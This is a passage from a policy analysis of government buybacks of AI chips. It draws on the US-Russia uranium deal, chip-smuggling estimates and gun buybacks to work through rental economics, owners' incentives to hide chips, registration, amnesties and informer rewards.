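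- Enrichment: 183 × $82.10 ≈ $15,000 per kilogram of weapons uranium
- Natural uranium: an expected $4 billion ÷ 500,000 kilograms = $8,000 per kilogram
- Total: $23,000 × 500,000 kilograms ≈ $11.5 billion

This is close to the $12 billion that officials expected. USEC paid Tenex for the enrichment within 60 days of each delivery and resold the fuel to power companies, mostly under multiyear contracts. Unlike Nunn–Lugar funding, the purchase money did not need Congress's approval each year.

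Taxpayers bore some of the programme's cost, although USEC later said they had paid nothing. The Energy Department paid for the monitoring, and Congress had to provide $325 million in 1998 to rescue the deal.

### An agent that competed with its supplier

USEC had its own fuel to sell. Falkenrath (1996), in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, put USEC's production cost at $60 per SWU, which was artificially low because of government subsidies. Each SWU it bought from Russia at $82 therefore reduced its profit by about $22. The purchases also gave money to a competitor and left USEC's own plants with less to do. USEC bought nothing in 1994. According to Neff's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, Russia offered in 1996 to deliver fuel from 18 tonnes of weapons uranium a year, but USEC refused to take more than 12 because it wanted to protect its plants' profitability.

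Falkenrath blamed the officials who had given the company sole control of the purchases, not the company itself, whose managers had a duty to make money. He warned that selling the company to private investors would make the problem permanent. The government sold it anyway in July 1998, raising about $1.9 billion.

In 1999 USEC threatened to resign as agent unless it received $200 million. The market price had dropped below the fixed price it had agreed to pay Russia, and USEC argued that the deal was costing it the profits that investors had expected. Neff replied that USEC had been earning about $30 per SWU on Russian fuel because it had inherited contracts to sell at high prices. USEC backed down after the government refused to pay and began interviewing possible replacements.

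### The natural uranium nobody would pay for

The more damaging dispute was over the natural uranium. Under the original contract, USEC could delay payment until it used or resold the uranium, possibly until 2013. American limits on cheap uranium imports kept USEC from reselling much. In 1996, as it prepared USEC for sale, Congress relieved the company of this debt and made Russia the owner of an equivalent amount of uranium.

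Russia now had to find its own buyers. This was difficult, according to the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, because at full pace Russia would have 9,000 tonnes of uranium a year to sell, more than half of what all American reactors used, and both the United States and Europe restricted sales. In June 1998, three Western companies provisionally agreed to buy the uranium. Later that month, documents for USEC's share sale revealed that USEC planned to sell more than 60 million pounds of uranium it had received from the government. Analysts cut their price forecasts by up to 40%, and the three companies wanted new terms.

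Russia suspended deliveries in August 1998. In September, President Yeltsin told President Clinton that he was about to announce the end of the deal, and Clinton talked him out of it. Congress then provided the $325 million, which bought the uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries. The Energy Department also promised to keep this uranium, and 30 million pounds of its own, off the market for ten years. The department had paid about $12 a pound, and the market price was around $35 when the last shipment arrived in 2013, so the purchase proved a good investment.

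GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) shows how far deliveries fell behind the contract, which the two companies had amended in 1995 and 1996 to speed them up:

| Year | Weapons uranium due, tonnes | Diluted, tonnes | Paid by USEC for enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | $92 million |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | $182 million |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | $206 million |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | $300 million |
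| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | $381 million |
| Total | 94 | 74.8 | $1,161 million |

Equipment problems in 1995 caused 3.9 tonnes of the shortfall, and interrupted shipments caused the rest. GAO counts five interruptions by late 2000, three of them over unsold natural uranium. The other two involved faulty shipping cylinders and a Swiss company trying to collect a debt from the Russian government. Shipments stopped in May 2000 because an American court might have awarded Tenex's money to the company. They resumed after Clinton issued an order protecting the money from creditors.

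### The move to market prices

The fixed price was due to expire at the end of 2001. USEC proposed replacing it with an average of published prices over the previous three years, less a discount of 12% to 13%. Neff calculated that, by spring 2001, Russia would have received about $73 per SWU under this formula while USEC resold the fuel for about $105. American prices had risen because USEC had announced the closure of one of its two plants and filed a trade complaint against its European competitors. Under a three-year average, the price paid to Russia would have reflected that increase only slowly.

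The two companies agreed in 2002. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russia accepted a cut of about $20 from the old price of $90, and that the stand-off could have caused a fuel shortage in the United States. Russia had about 397 tonnes left to dilute in November 2000 and finished in 2013, an average of 30 tonnes a year. The contract set the same rate, so the later disputes did not delay the programme overall.

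USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, less than three months after the last shipment, and emerged later that year as Centrus Energy. It had struggled with old plants that used a lot of electricity, an expensive project to replace them, and weak demand after the 2011 Fukushima accident. World Nuclear News' *Centrus files first results* noted that the new company had no working enrichment plant. If USEC had failed ten years earlier, the programme might have stopped until the government found another buyer. GAO had warned in 2000 that officials had no plan for replacing USEC.

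### Renting out bought chips

Nobody appears to have applied the uranium deal to AI chips, so the comparisons and estimates below are inferences. The closest equivalent would be for a public body to buy chips and rent them out for permitted work, such as running existing models or scientific simulations.

Suppose a government bought 100,000 B200s for $40,000 each, or $4 billion in total. By the earlier estimates, a long contract would bring in about $3.56 an hour per chip, and customers would rent each chip 90% of the time. Running costs would be $0.90 an hour, and the chips would account for 70% of the income left after those costs.

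- Rent: $3.56 × 8,760 hours × 90% × 100,000 ≈ $2.8 billion a year
- Power, space, repairs and staff: $0.90 × 8,760 hours × 100,000 ≈ $0.8 billion a year
- The chips' share: 70% × $2.0 billion ≈ $1.4 billion a year

Over four years the chips would earn about $5.7 billion. If the government borrowed at 4%, that income would be worth $5.1 billion on the day of purchase, more than the chips had cost. The result depends heavily on the rent:

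| Rent | Hourly rate | Value of four years' income | Share of $4 billion recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% higher | $3.99 | $6.0 billion | 150% |
| Current long-term rate | $3.56 | $5.1 billion | 128% |
| 30% lower | $2.49 | $3.0 billion | 75% |
| 60% lower | $1.42 | $0.8 billion | 21% |

The government would break even if it rented the chips out at about $3.00 an hour. As explained earlier, a training ban alone could push the rent below that, and a production stop could push it back up.

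The government profits at the current rate only because the $40,000 it pays for a chip is less than the chip's rental value. An owner free to refuse would want at least $54,000, and at that price the government would recover about 95% of its money. Renting out the chips could therefore pay for most of a voluntary buyback if rents did not fall, but it would make a clear profit only if the government forced owners to sell for less.

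The timing would also be less favourable than it was for uranium. USEC paid for each shipment as it arrived, over 18 years, and could resell the fuel soon afterwards. A chip buyer would have to raise the whole $4 billion before collecting any rent. It could instead pay sellers a share of the rent as it came in, but sellers would then bear the risk of falling rents. Some might stop handing over chips if rents fell, as Russia stopped shipping fuel.

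A cloud company would be an obvious agent to find customers for the government's chips, but it would have the same conflict of interest as USEC, because any customer it found could have rented the company's own chips instead. The government could appoint several agents, so that no single one could hold up the programme, and pay each a fee per hour rented. It could also sign long contracts with customers before buying the chips. A price formula based on a three-year average would not work, because rents can double in weeks.

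### Leasing chips back and selling parts

The government could also buy the chips and lease them back to their former owner, who would run only permitted work on them. The chips would stay in the same building, and the owner already has servers, staff and customers.

In the example above, the company would receive $4 billion and pay the chips' share of the income, $1.4 billion a year, for four years. This resembles a loan at about 15% interest, roughly the return investors want on CoreWeave's newest bonds. A company that could borrow at a lower rate would have little reason to agree. If the government lowered the payment to $1.1 billion a year, it would just cover its own borrowing cost at 4%, and the company would get a very cheap loan that it could spend on more chips. In return, the government would own the chips and could withdraw them when the lease ended, without having to buy them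 then.

Selling parts would recover much less. The chip's high-speed memory sits in the same package as the processor and is hard to remove intact, and a government would probably want to destroy it anyway to keep it out of new AI chips. Ordinary server memory is easier to sell. A typical eight-chip server might hold 32 removable modules of 64 gigabytes each. At an assumed $500 each, they would sell for $16,000, or $2,000 per AI chip, about 5% of a B200's price. The government could sell these modules only if it had bought the whole server and not just the chips. It couldn't do this with GB200 systems, because their main memory is soldered to the board.

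### Keeping rented chips out of training

Chips differ from uranium mainly in how easily someone could reverse the change. Turning 30.5 kilograms of reactor fuel back into 1 kilogram of weapons uranium takes about 36 SWU by the industry's standard formula. That would have cost only about $3,000 at the 1993 price, but it requires an enrichment plant, which few countries have. The fuel also went to the United States, where reactors burned it. By contrast, a customer renting enough connected B200s could switch from permitted work to training just by running different software.

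An owner could make this harder by altering the chips, for example by permanently disabling the fast connections between them. But running the largest models also requires many connected chips, so the alteration would reduce the rent. If it cut the rent by 30%, the government in the example would lose about $2.1 billion over four years. Monitoring the chips instead would be cheaper if it cost less than about $590 million a year. The Energy Department's uranium monitoring cost about $9 million a year in the 1990s, although checking what software is running on 100,000 chips is a very different job.

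The government could also rent out the chips for a while and then destroy them. After two years at the current rate, it would have recovered about two-thirds of the $4 billion, and destroying the chips then would give up another $2.5 billion in rent. Destroying them on the first day would give up the full $5.1 billion, but would take them out of use during the years when they were most useful for training.

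## Getting owners to declare chips instead of hiding them

A buyback can reach only the chips that officials find or owners reveal. The hyperscalers could hardly hide theirs, but nobody has a full list of the roughly 9 million H100-equivalents that smaller owners hold. Some of those owners broke the law to get their chips. Each smaller owner would compare the government's offer with what it could gain by not declaring its chips.

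### The owner's calculation

An owner deciding whether to hide a chip has to estimate four quantities:

- *q* = the chance that officials find the chip during its working life
- *V* = what the chip will earn or sell for if they do not find it
- *F* = the penalty if they do, on top of losing the chip
- *c* = the cost of keeping the chip hidden

The expected gain from hiding is (1 − *q*)*V* − *qF* − *c*. An owner who cares only about money will hand the chip over if the government offers more than that. Suppose the chip is worth $60,000 while hidden, the chance of discovery is 30%, the penalty is $50,000 and concealment costs $5,000:

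- Expected value of the chip: 0.7 × $60,000 = $42,000
- Expected penalty: 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000
- Gain from hiding: $42,000 − $15,000 − $5,000 = $22,000

The government would have to offer more than $22,000 to bring in a hidden chip. By the earlier estimate, a three-year-old H100 is worth about $16,500 to a legal owner, so a fair price for a declared chip might not be enough.

| Change to the example | Offer needed |
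|---|---|
| None | $22,000 |
| Chance of discovery falls to 10% | $44,000 |
| Chance of discovery rises to 50% | $0 |
| Penalty doubles to $100,000 | $7,000 |
| Hidden value halves to $30,000 | $1,000 |

Raising *q* by one percentage point lowers the necessary offer by $1,100, because an owner who is caught loses the $60,000 chip and pays a $50,000 penalty. With 100,000 hidden chips, raising *q* by ten points would save the government $1.1 billion. It could therefore reasonably spend several hundred million dollars on investigators before raising its offer.

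The owner acts on its own estimate of *q*, which may be far from the true value. An owner who has never heard of a prosecution will probably guess low. Small yearly risks also add up, so a 10% chance of discovery each year becomes a 34% chance over four years.

The numbers would differ greatly between owners. The values below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Owner | *q* | *V* | *F* | *c* | Gain from hiding |
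|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company listed on a stock exchange | 0.95 | $60,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | −$197,000 |
| Small reseller | 0.15 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 | $43,500 |
| State-backed project | 0.10 | $200,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $160,000 |

The cloud company would be foolish to hide its chips, because its auditors, lenders and suppliers all have records of them and hundreds of employees know where they are. It might still fight the government in court over the price.

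The reseller may have bought chips through several intermediaries. It also has few assets, so it could close down and leave a large fine unpaid, which is why *F* is only $30,000. Even if Parliament set the fine at $1 million per chip, the reseller's decision would not change much.

For the state-backed project, *V* is mostly the advantage that secret computing power might give the state over its rivals. *F* is zero because the project's own government will not prosecute it. To get the project to declare its chips, a buyback would have to offer about ten times the earlier middle price per H100-equivalent.

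Krueger's mark-up for unaccounted-for chips is aimed at owners like the reseller, but it could also encourage other owners to hide their chips. If the government paid $43,500 for an undeclared H100 and $16,500 for a declared one, a company with 1,000 declared chips would gain $27 million by removing them from its records and later turning them in as undeclared. Officials could prevent this by restricting the mark-up to chips missing from records that predate the announcement. But they would still be paying lawbreakers more than honest owners, which would be hard to defend in public.

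### How a pause encourages hiding and waiting

As the table shows, doubling a chip's hidden value from $30,000 to $60,000 raises the necessary offer from $1,000 to $22,000. A pause could easily double that value by making chips scarce, especially if hidden chips were the only ones left for training.

Better algorithms could raise a chip's value further. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Wear would gradually reduce the chip's value.

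A government would therefore pay least for hidden chips if it collected them before stopping production, although factories would meanwhile keep adding to the stock.

Owners may also hold out for more money. Suppose the government offers $22,000 today and an owner expects $40,000 in a year. If the chance of discovery during that year is 10% and the penalty is still $50,000, waiting is worth 0.9 × $40,000 − 0.1 × $50,000 = $31,000, so the owner waits. If the owner expects the offer to drop to $15,000, waiting is worth only $8,500. An owner who is unsure whether the price will rise to $40,000 or stay at $22,000 will wait if they put the chance of a rise above about 44%.

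This leaves out interest and anything the chip earns in the meantime, and the earnings would make waiting more attractive. Governments have given owners good reason to expect higher prices later. For example, the US government raised the price of gold after its 1933 recall, so people who had obeyed missed the increase.

### How many chips officials could find

The most optimistic published estimate is that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips using the power demand of large sites and chip companies' sales records. Alexander attributed this view to the AI Futures Project in Astral Codex Ten.

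Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide by a Japanese consultant, describes the steps in the scenario:

1. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, and their suppliers declare the matching sales. Analysts from many countries compare the lists.
2. Within a year, officials account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents at that point in the story.
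3. About 1% of the computing power sold remains untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips.
4. Satellite images reveal data centres containing half of that.
5. For the last 0.5%, both governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

The last step is a small buyback in a plan that otherwise leaves chips with their owners. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's total in the scenario, that total is about 280 million, and the last 0.5% is 1.4 million. In the scenario, 2,800 H100-equivalents are worth roughly $18 million, so buying 1.4 million at that price would cost about $9 billion, before any mark-up.

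Hamamoto points out that the 98.5% figure is Alexander's and that, in the scenario itself, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Both figures are close to the results of the group's separate modelling of covert projects. The group estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort started a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof.

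If officials found 98.5% of today's 48 million H100-equivalents, the roughly 720,000 they missed would have about as much computing power as Amazon's site in Indiana. Those chips would be far less useful scattered among hundreds of owners than held by one government.

Researchers working from public sources have located a much smaller share of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch looked only for very large sites and could not compel anyone to answer questions, so a government with legal powers would do much better. Even so, the 98.5% figure is an untested forecast of what two cooperating governments could achieve.

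The size of a site makes the biggest difference to how easily it can be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Satellites may miss smaller sites. At the same ratio, a cluster of 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary commercial buildings. Smaller sites also have fewer staff and leave less paperwork.

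An owner could still break the draft treaties with a cluster of that size, because it would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in less than four months. Training a frontier model takes far more operations and, according to Barnett, 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so one such cluster would not let its owner match the leading companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Following Scher and colleagues, they divide enforcement into watching chips in known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. The first two remain workable even if small numbers of chips become dangerous, because inspectors can check chips one at a time and few factories make them. The search for hidden chips fails first, yet the proposals give it less attention than watching known facilities.

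Six of the eight include satellite surveillance, and five protect whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables of policies don't include paying owners to come forward. Payment would help most with small clusters, where the other methods are weakest.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments track all new chips, they need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. A buyback of those chips could then be a single campaign with an end date.

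Kokotajlo is confident that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists many necessary inspection and monitoring systems that do not exist yet. Both can be right, because most chips are in places that are easy to find, but officials would still have to trust the first declarations and prove that nothing was missing.

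### What smuggling shows about hidden chips

Some owners have already hidden AI chips from the US government by smuggling them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled, based on how many chips had gone missing from legal supply chains and how many chips Chinese dealers were selling.

Epoch's final estimate blends two figures, one based on missing chips and the other on dealers. For the first, Epoch listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false accusations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers by a plausible volume for each, which gave about 700,000.

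Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

Two alleged cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list of diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million worth arrived. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove that the rest went to China.

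Fortune (2026) reports on a smaller prosecution in which Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive in New York, allegedly drafted a message in March 2024 to find partners for selling Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The message, quoted in court records, described the business as lucrative, with millions of dollars in profit on each order. His business partner, Stanley Yi Zheng, allegedly replied 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

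US authorities have also put location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers to build cases against smugglers, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune (2025).

Other hidden chips show up in ordinary paperwork. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutes bought the chips directly.

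Smuggling prices give a rough idea of what a hidden chip could be worth to its owner. Epoch says smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. It is therefore quite plausible that a hidden chip would be worth $60,000 after a pause.

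Epoch assumes that investigators or journalists notice about 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. It chose that figure partly because detection rates are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. This is close to the 30% in the worked example, but it includes chips that are noticed and never recovered. Most smuggled chips are now in China, where selling them is legal, so American investigators can expose a shipment and still be unable to seize the chips. CNAS adds that past Chinese smuggling of American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. For a buyer in China, both *q* and *F* may be close to zero.

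### Gun buybacks in Australia and New Zealand

Chip smuggling shows how people avoid a trade ban. Gun buybacks are more like a chip recall, because governments banned guns that people already owned legally and then paid for them. The comparison with chips is an inference.

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments then banned most semi-automatic rifles and semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns, and paid owners according to published price lists during an amnesty of about a year. Owners handed in about 640,000 guns and received roughly A$300 million. That was a fifth of the country's guns, based on a common estimate of 3.2 million.

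Nobody knows what share of the banned guns this was. New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania had not required owners to register rifles and shotguns, so officials had no list to compare with the guns they received. Some critics put the share as low as 20%. In 2016 the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission estimated that people illegally held at least 250,000 rifles and shotguns. If all of those were guns that owners had kept after the 1996 ban, owners had handed in about 72% of the banned guns.

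Australia continued to offer amnesties. One in 2017 brought in about 57,000 guns without payment, and a permanent amnesty began in July 2021. Both suggest that some people will give up an illegal item years later if they no longer fear prosecution. They may do so because they inherited it or stopped using it.

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns within a month of the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch. Police bought them from July to December, paying 25% to 95% of a base price depending on condition. After that, anyone who kept one risked up to five years in prison. Owners gave up about 60,000, but estimates of how many banned guns there were ranged from about 55,000 to more than 170,000, so the scheme may have collected nearly all of them or only about a third.

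The only banned guns that New Zealand police had individual records for were about 15,000 military-style semi-automatics, whose owners they could contact one by one. The country opened a full gun register in 2023, four years after the buyback, so the register couldn't be used to measure it.

| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns handed in | About 640,000 | About 60,000 |
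| Possible share of the banned guns | 20% to about 72% | About 35% to nearly all |
| Records beforehand | No register of rifles and shotguns in three states | Register of one category only |

Chips would be easier to collect than guns in some ways. A gun still works after 50 years in a cupboard, while a chip needs electricity and cooling to run and is out of date within a decade. Chip ownership is also far more concentrated. But most gun owners couldn't make money from a banned rifle, whereas someone with a hidden chip could earn thousands of dollars a year from it. The gun figures are therefore a poor guide to what share of hidden chips owners would hand in, though they are still a good reason to count chips before banning them.

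### Registration before a price

Owners have the least reason to hide chips before anyone has proposed to take them, so a government could require them to register every AI chip well before it announced a buyback or a price. If a buyback came later, an owner would have to account for each registered chip, and *q* for that chip would be close to 1.

Officials could start with new sales, which would soon make up most of the stock of chips. CNAS (2025) recommends that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad, and that designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips.

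Several servers can check a chip's location by each sending it a signal and timing the reply. A reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick one proves that the chip is near that server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this method as highly feasible and estimates that it would take two to four years to develop. The method is precise enough to show which country a chip is in, but not which building.

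Registration fails if owners see it as the first step towards confiscation. American gun owners have feared this for decades, and in 1986 Congress banned a federal gun register. Chip owners who read proposals for a pause could come to fear the same thing. A register would also go out of date as people sold chips, and a rival state or thief who obtained it would know where the most valuable hardware was. Checking the register would take staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the US agency that enforces export controls as extremely constrained.

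### A falling price and a short amnesty

A price that falls after the buyback opens gives owners a reason to sell early. The government might pay $30,000 per H100 in the first month, $25,000 in the second, $20,000 in the third and nothing afterwards. An owner who would gain $22,000 by hiding a chip would sell it by the end of the second month.

The schedule works only if owners believe it. They know that a legislature that sees few chips arriving will be tempted to extend the deadline or raise the price. The guarantee suggested earlier, which pays early sellers the difference if the price later rises, would also help here. If the government had already bought 500,000 chips, raising the price by $10,000 per chip would mean paying those sellers another $5 billion, so owners would have less reason to expect a rise.

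A falling price also wastes money at the start. If most owners would have accepted $20,000 a chip, a government that pays them $30,000 overpays by $10,000 a chip. The schedule also doesn't help owners in countries where the news arrives late or where they need months to arrange transport.

Anyone holding smuggled chips would also need an amnesty, because turning in a chip would reveal the crime. If the government paid $30,000 for a chip and the penalty were $50,000, the owner would lose $20,000 by coming forward. An amnesty would remove the penalty for people who declare in time and keep it for everyone else.

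An amnesty should be short and cover only chips bought before a fixed date, since smugglers could otherwise keep importing chips to sell to the government. Repeated amnesties would weaken the threat of prosecution, because owners would learn to wait for the next one. An American amnesty also would not bind other governments or private lenders, so Singapore could still prosecute a reseller, and a bank could still demand repayment of its loan. Prosecutors might object because the amnesty could let people they had spent years investigating escape prosecution.

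### Anonymous handover

Some owners might accept both the price and the amnesty but distrust the government offering them. Officials could let a law firm or a neutral agency receive the chips, test them and pass on the money without revealing the seller's name.

Owners can quickly lose trust in a buyback if their details leak. In December 2019, shortly before New Zealand's gun buyback ended, a software fault let a gun dealer see the details of other people who had signed up, and police took the website offline. A leaked list of people selling chips to the government would be more dangerous if some had bought them from organised smugglers.

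Letting sellers stay anonymous makes it harder to exclude chips that are stolen, belong to a lender or have already been sold to the government. Officials could still check each chip's built-in digital key against the maker's records, but this might identify the first buyer and deter the sellers the scheme was meant to attract. Banks have to know who receives large payments, so anonymous sales of more than a few chips would probably need a legal exemption. The government also could not tell whether an anonymous seller had handed in all their chips or kept the best ones.

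### Rewards for informers

A hidden cluster needs people to install it, repair it and pay its bills. Suppose 20 people know about one and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If a reward raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. In the worked example, that would reduce the owner's gain from hiding the chip from about $18,500 to less than zero, so the owner would give it up without payment.

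The effect is much weaker for small sites. If only five people know, the same reward raises the chance from about 10% to 23%. The calculation also treats each person's decision as independent, but colleagues may all be loyal or all be frightened.

The United States already pays for tips about other offences. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and in 2023 it awarded one person about $279 million. Senators proposed a similar scheme for chip export violations in 2025.

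Rewards for reporting hidden chips attract false and malicious reports, especially from competitors, and each report takes time to investigate. An owner might also arrange for a friend to report the chips if the reward was larger than the penalty. The law would have to bar anyone who had helped hide the chips from collecting a reward. In a country where the government runs the secret site, an informer risks prison or worse, so the reward would have to include a safe way for the informer and their family to leave.

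### Penalties for managers

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, while the manager who decided to hide the chips may have earned a bonus from them. Personal penalties would give that manager a stronger reason to declare the chips. Under US export law, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can already face up to 20 years in prison.

A chip law could require a named director to sign a statement each year that the company had declared all its chips. American executives sign similar statements about their companies' accounts. Lawyers and auditors would want evidence before letting the director sign, so people inside the company would do some of the searching for undeclared chips.

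This would have the most effect on large companies, which are the least likely to hide chips anyway. Prosecutors have to prove that a manager knew about the hidden chips, and the owner of a shell company can appoint a director who knows nothing. Harsh penalties can also discourage late confessions, because a director who discovers undeclared chips after signing, or an owner who missed the amnesty, may decide that silence is safer. The government could encourage them to come forward by accepting late declarations with a modest fine and no payment for the chips.

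These measures depend on each other. Without investigators, few owners would believe they needed an amnesty. Rewards for informers might frighten owners, but they would have no safe way to come forward unless there was also an amnesty. A sensible order would be to register chips first, then start paying informers, and then open a single buyback, with a price that falls over time and an amnesty that ends on the same day as the buyback.

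### A government that wants a secret stock

All of this assumes that the authorities want to find the chips. A government that keeps a secret stock controls the police who would search for it, the courts that would punish the owner and the records that would reveal it. If it saw the stock as essential to its security, it would also refuse even a buyback offer of about $115 billion, the price of 720,000 H100-equivalents at the $160,000 each used in the illustration above.

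Barnett warns that states expecting a worldwide ban might also stockpile chips before it began. Others might refuse to let foreigners count the chips in their military data centres. An honest government would then have trouble proving that it was hiding nothing, and its rivals might keep secret chips as insurance.

A cash offer could make this worse, because a state could sell its oldest chips through the buyback, keep the newest and point to the sale as evidence of good faith. Other governments could still pay individual scientists and technicians to inform on a secret project, but that would be an intelligence operation rather than a buyback.

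The AI Futures Project does not expect every hidden chip to be found. It estimates from its modelling that a secret project would have about a 10% chance of matching top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. The chance is low partly because the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Alexander writes that a state with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Those estimates depend on how fast algorithms improve in secret, which nobody can measure. If the estimates are roughly right, other countries could tolerate a small hidden stock for some years, provided that they controlled new chip production and the stock's owner could not replace chips as they failed.
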